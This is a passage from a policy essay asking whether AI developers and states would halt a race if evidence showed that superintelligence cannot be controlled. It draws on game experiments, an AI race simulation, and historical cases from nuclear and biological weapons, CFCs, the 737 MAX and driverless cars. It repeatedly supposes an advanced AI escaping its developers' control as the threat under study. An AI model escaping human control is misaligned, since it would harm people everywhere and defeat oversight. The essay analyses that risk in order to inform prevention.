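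A negative finding would probably arrive after the race had started, when competitors were already committed. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested something close to this with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90% of what they had left. In three of the four versions, the threshold could at first be anything from $0 to $240. Halfway through two of these, a warning that the players had not expected narrowed the range:

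| What the group knew | Average total contribution | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

The precise warning significantly raised contributions in the second half of the game, while the looser one did not. This suggests that a group that has started badly can recover when better evidence arrives. But even after the precise warning, only two of the ten groups contributed the $132 that would have made them completely safe. The average group needed about $1.30 more per person to reach that level. The improvement in the chance of avoiding the loss was not statistically significant, with only ten groups in each version.

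The warnings in this experiment made the danger easier to locate but did not move the expected threshold. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that news of a closer danger could either motivate people or make them choke under pressure. A finding that AI is harder to control than everyone thought would be that kind of news. These threshold games also offered no prize for beating the other players, so they included a shared catastrophe but not a race.

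### Simulated races with informed players

In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, teams race to build advanced AI that may turn out to be unsafe. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually represent the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn, they choose policies and divide their research effort, and they may keep either secret. If several teams finish the most advanced AI at the same time, each rolls dice to determine whether its system is safe, and one unsafe system means a bad ending for everyone.

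Most of the players knew about the danger. In at least 10 sessions, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. Even so, company teams usually raced. They spent much of their time persuading governments that safety mattered, but often gave it low priority in their own research. Government teams tended to react late, and when they acted firmly early on, their attention sometimes moved elsewhere in later turns.

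Some teams agreed to slow down, but deception was common. In one of the paper's examples, a team playing Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI capabilities until the safety research is complete, then secretly keeps advancing them. Talks near the end of a session usually failed to satisfy both states, and the agreements they produced often broke down in the closing minutes. The best outcomes came when teams recognised the problem early, built trust over several simulated years and agreed on strict verification.

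These sessions are better evidence of how a deal might fail than of how often it would. The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, so the racing is not surprising. The three facilitators who judged the players' moves had also helped to design the game and write the paper. They filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The broken treaties are more informative, because the rules did not require anyone to cheat. But players knew that the session would soon be over, so a late betrayal had fewer consequences for them than it would for governments that have to deal with each other afterwards.

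### Students, online players, boards and cabinets

The people who run AI companies chose to enter the race, while the online players and students in these experiments joined a study and received a role. If people who enjoy competition or discount danger are more likely to found AI companies, the participants may be more cautious than the people who run those companies.

Other differences suggest that real decision-makers would be more careful. The online players had two minutes for each choice and nobody to consult. A board can take weeks, commission its own tests and hear from people who disagree. Discussion improved some judgements by the British aid officials described earlier. Cabinets also have to answer to voters. But the experiments also left out pressures that could make decision-makers less careful, such as directors' duties to investors and the influence on ministers of military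 advisers whose job is to worry about rivals.

The size of an effect in a laboratory is therefore a poor predictor of its size outside one. The 56% figure does not mean that 56% of AI companies would continue at a 90% risk of disaster. The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over, especially when it appears in several kinds of game. For example, students who knew where the threshold was did better than students who did not, and Hurlstone and colleagues found the same among staff and students in Australia under different rules. Fernández Domingos and Han did not find a difference between 60% and 90% risk, but that result does not yet have support from other kinds of game.

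The experiments differ most from a real AI race in their stakes. People may gamble with a £2 prize out of curiosity or boredom, and a 90% chance of losing it is not frightening. Leaders deciding whether to build a system that might escape their control would have far more to fear, but also far more to gain by winning, so we cannot infer from the larger stakes alone whether they would race more or less than the players did.

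## Have states ever slowed a weapons programme because of an adverse finding?

Governments have occasionally restricted or given up weapons after learning how dangerous they were, with far more at stake than players competing for £2. Four cases from the nuclear and biological arms races are well documented. The fear that an atomic bomb would set fire to the air proved mistaken. President Harry Truman overruled the advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb. When fallout from nuclear tests alarmed the public, the main nuclear powers moved their tests underground. Biological weapons are the only case of the four in which a state gave up a working weapon outright, and its rival then secretly expanded its own programme.

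### A bomb that might ignite the air

In 1942, early in the American effort to build an atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that might heat more air until the whole atmosphere burned. Hydrogen in the oceans might also fuse. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, crossed the country to discuss the idea with Arthur Compton, another leader of the project. As Philip Ball recounts in Nautilus, they feared that German scientists were building a bomb too, and decided to press ahead while others calculated the risk.

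Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at Los Alamos, soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's work. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that more realistic calculations had largely removed the fear by the time of a conference in Berkeley that summer.

The best-known version of the argument is LA-602, a report that Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They compared the energy that burning air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation, and chose the most dangerous value wherever they were unsure. The losses were always larger, though the margin shrank to a factor of about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. Heating enough air to that temperature would take on the order of a thousand tonnes of nuclear explosive, whereas the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium. Even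 so, they called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

Compton reportedly set a limit in advance. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in a 1959 magazine article, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. With some 2.3 billion people alive, that risk equals an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting later generations. Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

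The evidence for this limit is poor. Bethe insisted that the scientists had never calculated such a probability, because ignition was "simply impossible". Ball questions how much of Buck's interview took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Even if Compton did set a limit, the calculations never tested it, so nobody knows what he would have done if they had shown a risk of one in a thousand while he still believed that Germany was close behind.

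By 1942 Germany had mostly given up on a bomb, because its scientists doubted that they could finish one in time to affect the war. Ball concludes that fear of an uncontrolled reaction was not the reason, although the subject did come up. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not assure him that a nuclear reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the thought of turning the Earth into "a glowing star".

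The Americans learned late in 1944 that they had no German rival. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined the project to deter a Nazi bomb, asked to leave. He recalled 40 years later, in *Leaving the Bomb Project*, that many of his colleagues had joined for the same reason but stayed. The most common reason they gave was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had already remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

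Rotblat did not leave because of concerns about the bomb's safety, but his departure is relevant to any argument that a race would end if competitors stopped fearing one another. By the time the original rival disappeared, the project had new purposes, and security officials forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an ordinary atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to start fusion in a form of hydrogen. That fuel is cheap, and adding more of it makes the explosion larger, with no natural limit. American physicists had understood this since the war, but building the weapon became urgent in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Edward Teller and his allies called for an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, which they named the Super.

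In October 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers for an opinion on the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, put the odds of producing the weapon within five years at better than even. None of the eight members present supported an all-out effort. Six wanted an unconditional promise never to build it, warning that a bomb with unlimited power might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to make the same promise.

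Fermi and Rabi had a partial solution to the verification problem. The committee had concluded that only a full test could establish whether a design worked, and Fermi and Rabi thought instruments outside the Soviet Union would very probably detect a Soviet test. Each side could therefore have monitored the most important part of the promise without inspectors.

The advisers pointed out that if the Soviet Union built a Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its existing atomic bombs as with a Super. They recommended halting work on the Super and, as a substitute, making more atomic weapons and adapting them for the battlefield.

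The Atomic Energy Commission's five members voted three to two against developing the hydrogen bomb at that time. In their memorandum to Truman, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), they agreed on several points that favoured restraint. The bombs might add little by 1956 to the area the United States could destroy. An enemy could deliver a huge one by ship, which might make America more vulnerable than Russia. Perhaps ten of them might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, although the commission was still waiting for even a tentative answer on that. But they also agreed that the Soviet Union could probably build one about as quickly as the United States.

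The two dissenters, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling such weapons, and to build the Super if that failed and the military agreed. Strauss argued more generally in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) that the United States must be "as completely armed as any possible enemy". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *The United States Military Position* (1949), called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon and predicted that American restraint would not stop others from developing it.

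Truman sided with them. According to R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, he asked his three senior advisers whether the Russians could build the bomb. When they said yes, he replied that there was no choice. On 31 January 1950, he announced in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* that work would continue on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. An essay in The New York Review of Books notes that neither government held back or ever raised the possibility with the other.

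Both sides accepted that the Super would probably work and would be enormously destructive. They disagreed mainly about what would happen if only the Soviet Union had it. The scientists' own opinions also changed more than the evidence did. Galison and Bernstein found that Oppenheimer and Fermi supported the Super during the war, opposed it in late 1945, supported it again by 1947 and opposed it again in October 1949. They knew throughout that the weapon's power was unlimited.

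The United States might have lost very little by holding back. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, tried in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) to work out what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice and the Soviet Union had pursued the bomb anyway. In reality, the United States tested a ten-megaton device (equivalent to ten million tons of TNT) in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a true hydrogen bomb three years later. In York's worst plausible case, the Soviet test would still have happened on the same date, and the United States would have tested its own bomb within months afterwards or even slightly before. He thought the Soviet Union would more likely have taken until 1957 or 1958 without the 1952 American test, which showed Soviet scientists that a much better design existed and produced fallout that may have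 given them clues.

York was writing with hindsight about things Truman could not have known. He claimed only that a small chance of preventing the weapon was worth a small risk, not that restraint would probably have prevented it. Andrei Sakharov, one of the designers of the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. The best argument for restraint was therefore that it would have put the United States at little risk, not that the Soviet Union would have copied it.

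### Fallout and the test ban

Reines had already tried to estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to pollute the atmosphere before the commission raised the question, in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (1947), written at Los Alamos. Most people learned of the problem in 1954, when an American test went badly wrong.

On 1 March that year, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to a press report cited in *Experiment in Annihilation*, the bomb's designers expected a yield of four to six megatons. York gives the actual yield as 15 megatons. The designers had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in the fuel would add almost nothing to the yield. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard, one of whom died that September. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal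 Nehru, called for a halt to testing within weeks of the explosion.

Soviet leaders received much the same warning from their own experts. The historian David Holloway describes a 1954 paper in which leading Soviet nuclear scientists estimated that about a hundred large hydrogen bombs could make the Earth uninhabitable. In March of that year the prime minister, Georgy Malenkov, said publicly that a new world war would end civilisation, but his colleagues soon made him take it back, and both countries went on building the bombs.

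Scientists were sure that fallout from nuclear tests was spreading around the world, but unsure how much harm it did. Sakharov estimated in 1958 that every megaton exploded in the air would kill about 10,000 people over thousands of years. Teller compared the danger to trivial everyday risks. They disagreed partly about whether very small doses of radiation do any harm, which nobody could settle by observation because any extra cancers would be too few to detect among millions of ordinary ones. Public pressure for a ban, including from parents, grew before the question was settled, as radioactive strontium from the tests turned up in milk and in children's teeth.

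The Soviet Union announced a halt to nuclear tests in March 1958, just after finishing a series of them. The United States and Britain agreed to stop that autumn if the Soviet Union did, while all three negotiated a treaty. American scientists rushed to test before the deadline, carrying out 37 tests in Nevada in the last seven weeks and 77 in the whole year, more than in any previous year. By early November all three countries had stopped.

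The moratorium lasted almost three years, though it consisted only of separate declarations. The negotiators could not agree on how to detect underground explosions, which can resemble small earthquakes. Then the American physicist Albert Latter calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity might make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker, which made cheating look easier.

At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would resume testing. Sakharov had urged him not to, and Khrushchev told him to leave politics to the politicians. Dozens of explosions followed within about two months. One of them, the largest in history, broke windows more than 500 miles away. President John Kennedy accused the Soviet Union of preparing its tests while still negotiating. The United States resumed underground tests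 two weeks after the first Soviet explosion and atmospheric tests the following April.

The two governments reached a partial agreement in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance, but allowed them underground. The United States still wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to check for underground tests, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

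The treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France and China did not sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980. It did much less to slow weapons development. The US Joint Chiefs supported it on condition that a vigorous underground programme continued, and the United States carried out roughly twice as many tests after the treaty as before it. This was a joint version of "patch and continue", in which governments reduced the fallout that harmed their own citizens but kept testing weapons.

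Atmospheric tests released about 440 megatons in all, according to the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation. That is several times the combined yield of ten bombs of the size the commission had in mind in 1949. The tests harmed people, but the harm was spread too thinly for anyone to identify most of the victims. Governments went well past the level their experts had once feared would be seriously dangerous, and they stopped testing in the atmosphere because of public anger and a convenient alternative.

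### Biological weapons

The closest parallel to a finding that AI cannot be controlled comes from germ warfare. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. He said these weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including the risk of global epidemics. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to make the same promise. The United States already had working biological weapons, and it had destroyed its stocks by 1973.

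Uncontrollability was a concern, because a germ released as a weapon can drift with the wind, infect the attacker's own troops or change as it spreads. But several details of the decision suggest it was not the main reason.

The American arsenal consisted mostly of diseases such as anthrax and tularaemia, which do not readily pass from person to person. Military planners had preferred them partly because they were less likely to start an epidemic. In February 1970, Nixon also gave up toxins, which are poisons made by living things. Toxins cannot multiply or cause an epidemic, so the stated danger did not apply to them. But keeping them would have made his earlier promise harder to believe, because the same kind of plant could make both toxins and germ weapons. He kept chemical weapons for retaliation, and his administration exempted the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using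 in Vietnam.

Low military value explains these choices better. Commanders could not rely on biological weapons in battle because they act slowly and depend on the weather. Sea trials in the 1960s had suggested that they could infect animals over large areas, but the United States already had nuclear weapons, which could attack large areas more reliably. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of biological retaliation, but they could not argue that a Soviet monopoly would be intolerable, as they had argued about the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

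The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson gave the White House another reason to give up germ weapons. They were cheap, and by perfecting them the United States would show poorer countries how to threaten it. On this view, developing them would leave a country that already had stronger weapons worse off. Nixon also wanted credit for disarmament during an unpopular war.

The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and banned the whole class of weapons, but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its secret programme. From about 1973, an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat developed and produced biological weapons, and the programme as a whole eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western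 intelligence did not learn the scale of the programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The American example failed to persuade the Soviet Union partly because Soviet officials did not believe it was real. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues thought the United States had merely hidden its programme better. The biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov had also convinced the Soviet leadership that genetic engineering could produce new kinds of weapons and that their country was falling behind. The Soviet programme included smallpox and plague, which spread from person to person, so the danger Nixon had described did not deter the Soviet Union.

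The United States did not restart its own offensive programme, even after it began accusing the Soviet Union of cheating in the 1980s. It was therefore able to sustain a halt alone, but doing so did not make the world much safer from the weapon.

### Two explanations

One explanation for these decisions is that states stop when a finding makes a weapon less valuable to the state that owns it. Another is that they stop when they have a substitute. The cases compare as follows:

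| Case | Did the finding make the weapon less valuable to its owner? | Was there a substitute? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition | It would have, but the calculations were reassuring | None that Compton could rely on against a German bomb | The project continued |
| Hydrogen bomb | The advisers thought so, but the Joint Chiefs did not | Atomic bombs, though Truman was not satisfied with them | The programme expanded |
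| Nuclear testing | No, fallout made tests more harmful but not the bombs less useful | Underground tests | Tests moved underground |
| Biological weapons, United States | Yes, somewhat | Nuclear weapons | The programme ended |
| Biological weapons, Soviet Union | Not in its leaders' view | Nuclear weapons | The programme expanded |

Neither explanation fits every case. A substitute seems to have been necessary for stopping, since both restrictions that lasted had one, but it was not sufficient, because the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and still wanted biological ones. The value of the weapon explains the two biological decisions but not the test ban, which governments accepted even though their nuclear weapons were as useful as before.

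The hydrogen bomb suggests a more exact version of the second explanation: a state seems willing to stop alone when it believes that its substitute will protect it even from a rival that keeps going. In 1949 the United States had a large stock of atomic bombs, and York's analysis suggests that they would have been enough. But Truman was concerned with whether they would still be enough if the Soviet Union had a weapon a thousand times more powerful. In 1969, by contrast, nobody doubted that the United States could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

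By that standard, superintelligence looks more like the hydrogen bomb than like anthrax. A government that expects superintelligence to disarm a nuclear power has no substitute for it. But a government could stop, even if its rival did not, if it thought nuclear weapons and more limited, controllable AI would keep its country safe.

The strength of the evidence explains little about whether governments stopped. Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb even though its unlimited power was about as certain as a prediction in physics can be. When Nixon gave up biological weapons, nobody had measured how uncontrollable they were. Strong evidence may still be necessary to stop a programme when the weapon is valuable, but these cases don't test that, because none combined conclusive proof of uncontrollability with a weapon that a government badly wanted.

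The well-known cases are also a biased sample. Programmes that scientists abandon early, after a discouraging calculation or a failed test, leave fewer records and memoirs than famous weapons do. One less famous example is Project Pluto, an American cruise missile powered by an unshielded nuclear reactor. Its engine worked on the ground, but nobody could find a safe place to fly it, and ballistic missiles could already do its job. The Pentagon cancelled it in 1964. If there were many such decisions, the well-known cases understate how often an adverse finding stops a programme.

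Secrecy can bias the sample the other way. If Pasechnik had not defected and the Soviet Union had survived, historians might still list the 1972 convention as a case of both superpowers giving up a weapon because it was too dangerous to control.

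## Have scientists or companies stopped when the evidence turned against them?

Scientists depend on funders, and companies answer to regulators, courts and customers. Unlike rival states, they often have someone above them who can make all the competitors stop at once. Five cases from biology, chemistry and transport differ in how fierce the competition was and whether anyone used that power.

### Recombinant DNA

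In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genes from one organism to the DNA of another. One proposed experiment would have put genes from a tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. No accident had happened, and nobody knew whether such bacteria could escape from a laboratory and cause cancer.

In April 1974 Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who had planned that experiment, met a small group of colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. That July they published an open letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off until an international conference had assessed the hazards. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested but that the moratorium was "universally observed". The moratorium covered only the experiments that seemed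 most dangerous, which according to Time's *Doomsday* were those involving animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

The conference met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, about seven months after the letter appeared. The participants agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, the meeting led to the guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976. The NIH paid for much of American biology research, so a laboratory that broke the rules risked losing its funding.

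Scientists gave up little by waiting, because the pause was short, they could still do other experiments, and most of them expected to resume. Commercial interest was only beginning, though Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium.

In 1977 several teams were racing to clone the gene for insulin, and one at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier before the NIH had certified it. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The NIH relaxed its rules from the late 1970s as experiments continued without the feared accidents.

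### Mirror life

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it. In the worst case, it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

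Nobody has made such an organism yet. A group of 38 scientists warned against making one in December 2024, although they thought it was probably at least a decade away. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, reports that leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe now agree with the warning, including several who had been trying to make one. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who signed the warning, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

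Official bodies have moved more slowly. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's main public research funder merely added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. At a 2025 conference on the legacy of Asilomar, participants signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed.

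It is also hard to decide which research to restrict. Ireland (2026) explains in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* that individual mirror molecules cannot reproduce and could help scientists develop better medicines. But techniques for making them could also bring scientists closer to making a living mirror cell. Even a well-drawn limit would restrain only people who respected it. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that society can usually contain the harm when someone breaks the rules for a dangerous technology, but might not be able to with mirror life.

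Of the five cases, the halt to mirror bacteria research is the most similar to a finding that superintelligence cannot be controlled. The evidence is theoretical, the catastrophe would be shared and possibly irreversible, and researchers stopped without waiting for proof. But they gave up very little. The Carnegie Endowment says that mirror bacteria appear to offer no substantial benefits, whereas nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage. In terms of the race models, the winner's advantage is close to zero, so even a small chance of disaster is reason enough to stop. Nobody knows whether the restraint would last if a government or company found a valuable use for mirror bacteria.

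### DuPont and the ozone layer

To stop, the American chemical company DuPont would have had to give up a product it was already selling, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. In the mid-1970s, DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to produce them. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet radiation.

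DuPont promised to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that the company also tried to persuade Congress and regulators to wait two or three years while researchers, partly funded by the industry, tested the theory. The promise had no deadline and did not name anyone outside the company to judge which research was credible.

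Companies that bought CFCs acted sooner than those that made them. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would remove CFCs from its aerosols, and other companies followed. The US government then restricted most aerosol uses, but European producers carried on, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. When American regulators proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organise an industry group to fight them.

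The evidence then weakened for a time. In reports from 1982 and 1983, the US National Academy of Sciences put the expected loss of ozone at 2% to 4%, down from an earlier estimate of 10% to 15%. DuPont stopped funding its research on CFC substitutes, which would have been too expensive to compete while CFCs remained legal.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Scientists were still arguing about its cause in June 1986, when two DuPont experts began to reassess the danger. They concluded that growing CFC production would significantly deplete ozone in almost every scenario they tested. Senior managers accepted this, and in September DuPont publicly supported international limits. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in production by 2000.

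On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that the company stood by its old promise but saw no scientific case for dramatic cuts in CFCs. Greenpeace's paper *Du Pont* quotes the letter. Later that month, an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had fallen by as much as 3% since 1969 over some populated parts of the United States and Europe. Within a week, DuPont's managers agreed to phase out CFCs entirely. The Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* put the company's CFC sales at $600 million a year.

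DuPont said it had made the decision on the science alone. One of its executives told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt this account and argue that DuPont had made the important choice in 1986, partly for commercial reasons. CFCs had become barely profitable. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and it expected few rivals to be able to make them. Customers would pay those prices only if governments restricted CFCs. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the Montreal Protocol.

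The panel's report can explain why DuPont reversed its position so suddenly in March 1988. It showed that the damage had begun, and DuPont's officials expected it to bring stricter laws. The company's interest in substitutes cannot explain the timing, because it was much the same on 4 March as three weeks later. But evidence alone had not been enough in 1980, when DuPont fought new limits even though the National Academy had predicted a 16% loss of ozone. Without the prospect of profitable substitutes, DuPont would probably have resisted for longer in 1988 too.

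The substitutes were still uncertain. The Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that DuPont's main candidate for refrigerators needed at least five more years of safety tests, and that another promising compound had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol only once American negotiators could assure it that the terms would not favour its European competitors. The Europeans had suspected that DuPont called for limits because it had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes.

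In 1993, DuPont planned to end CFC production by the end of 1994, more than six years after announcing that it would stop. Governments had strengthened the Montreal Protocol in 1990 to require a complete phase-out by 2000, and had created a fund to help developing countries comply. According to UNEP, the United Nations' environment agency, 197 countries eventually ratified the treaty.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

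In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an airliner whose new engines were expected to be up to 15% more fuel-efficient. Boeing was planning an entirely new aircraft until American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, said it was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes. Boeing then decided to put new engines on its existing 737, at an estimated cost of $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft. This account comes from an 18-month investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, published as *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

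The larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor on the outside of the aircraft, and a faulty reading could trigger it repeatedly.

Boeing employees had noticed the main problems before the aircraft first carried passengers in May 2017:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds.
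- In 2013 Boeing staff decided not to present MCAS as a new function, because doing so could increase costs and lead to more scrutiny and pilot training.
- In 2015 an engineer questioned the reliance on one sensor.
- In 2016 another employee warned about repeated activations. A colleague replied that this was not a safety problem, except that a pilot who kept fighting the software could end up with the aircraft badly out of balance.

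The committee found no evidence that anyone at Boeing had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, about the simulator result. Boeing also got the FAA's approval to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a new 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond to such a fault but did not mention MCAS. In December, its analysts estimated that, without a software fix, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft could have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix ready by July 2019 and let the 737 MAX keep flying in the meantime.

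A rough calculation shows why that may have seemed acceptable. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years of service. About 350 aircraft flying for the seven months until July would total roughly 200 aircraft-years, so the chance of another crash before the repair was about 2%. That is alarming for an airliner, but low enough to tempt people who expect a repair soon to wait for it.

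The estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly, but there was already reason to doubt this. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft and regained control with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. The crew that crashed had no such help.

Boeing delivered nearly 150 more 737 MAX aircraft over the next five months. On 10 March 2019, MCAS caused a second crash, in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people on board. Within two days, China, Britain and several other countries had grounded the 737 MAX, but the FAA still said it saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after Boeing showed officials how similar the two flights had been, and did not let it return to service until late 2020.

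Boeing treated the fault in its aircraft as one that pilots could handle and engineers would soon fix. Stopping would have helped Airbus, whose planes did not have the fault. The FAA could have removed that difficulty by ordering a halt after the first crash, but it shared Boeing's confidence in pilots. Other governments could still protect their own passengers by banning the aircraft from their airspace, without persuading the US government to act. A ban at home would not protect a country from a superintelligence that had escaped control abroad.

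### Driverless cars

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the company had not at first disclosed the dragging, which Cruise disputed. Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country two days after the suspension, and its chief executive resigned in November. The company later admitted giving federal investigators a false report.

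Cruise repaired the software and returned some cars to the road with human drivers. In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi service. General Motors blamed the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market. The collision had delayed Cruise by more than a year while its rivals kept going, so competition helped to end the business, and those rivals continued developing driverless cars.

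Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, became the clear leader in driverless cars. On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred its cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). Another had tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). The DMV called the driving into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety".

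Waymo had already accepted a restriction and taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May, but its cars entered construction zones again. The DMV's new restriction lasts until Waymo shows that its corrections work. It applies only to California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, which *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists as Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The wider pause was voluntary, but Waymo gave up little because it could keep driving on city streets.

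Waymo's own published analyses have found that its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, so a regulator looking only at averages would have had little reason to intervene. The DMV objected to a specific failure: even after a repair, cars entered places they had been instructed to avoid.

### Nine cases compared

The table puts these five cases beside the four weapons programmes. The entries for certainty and rivalry are judgements, not measurements.

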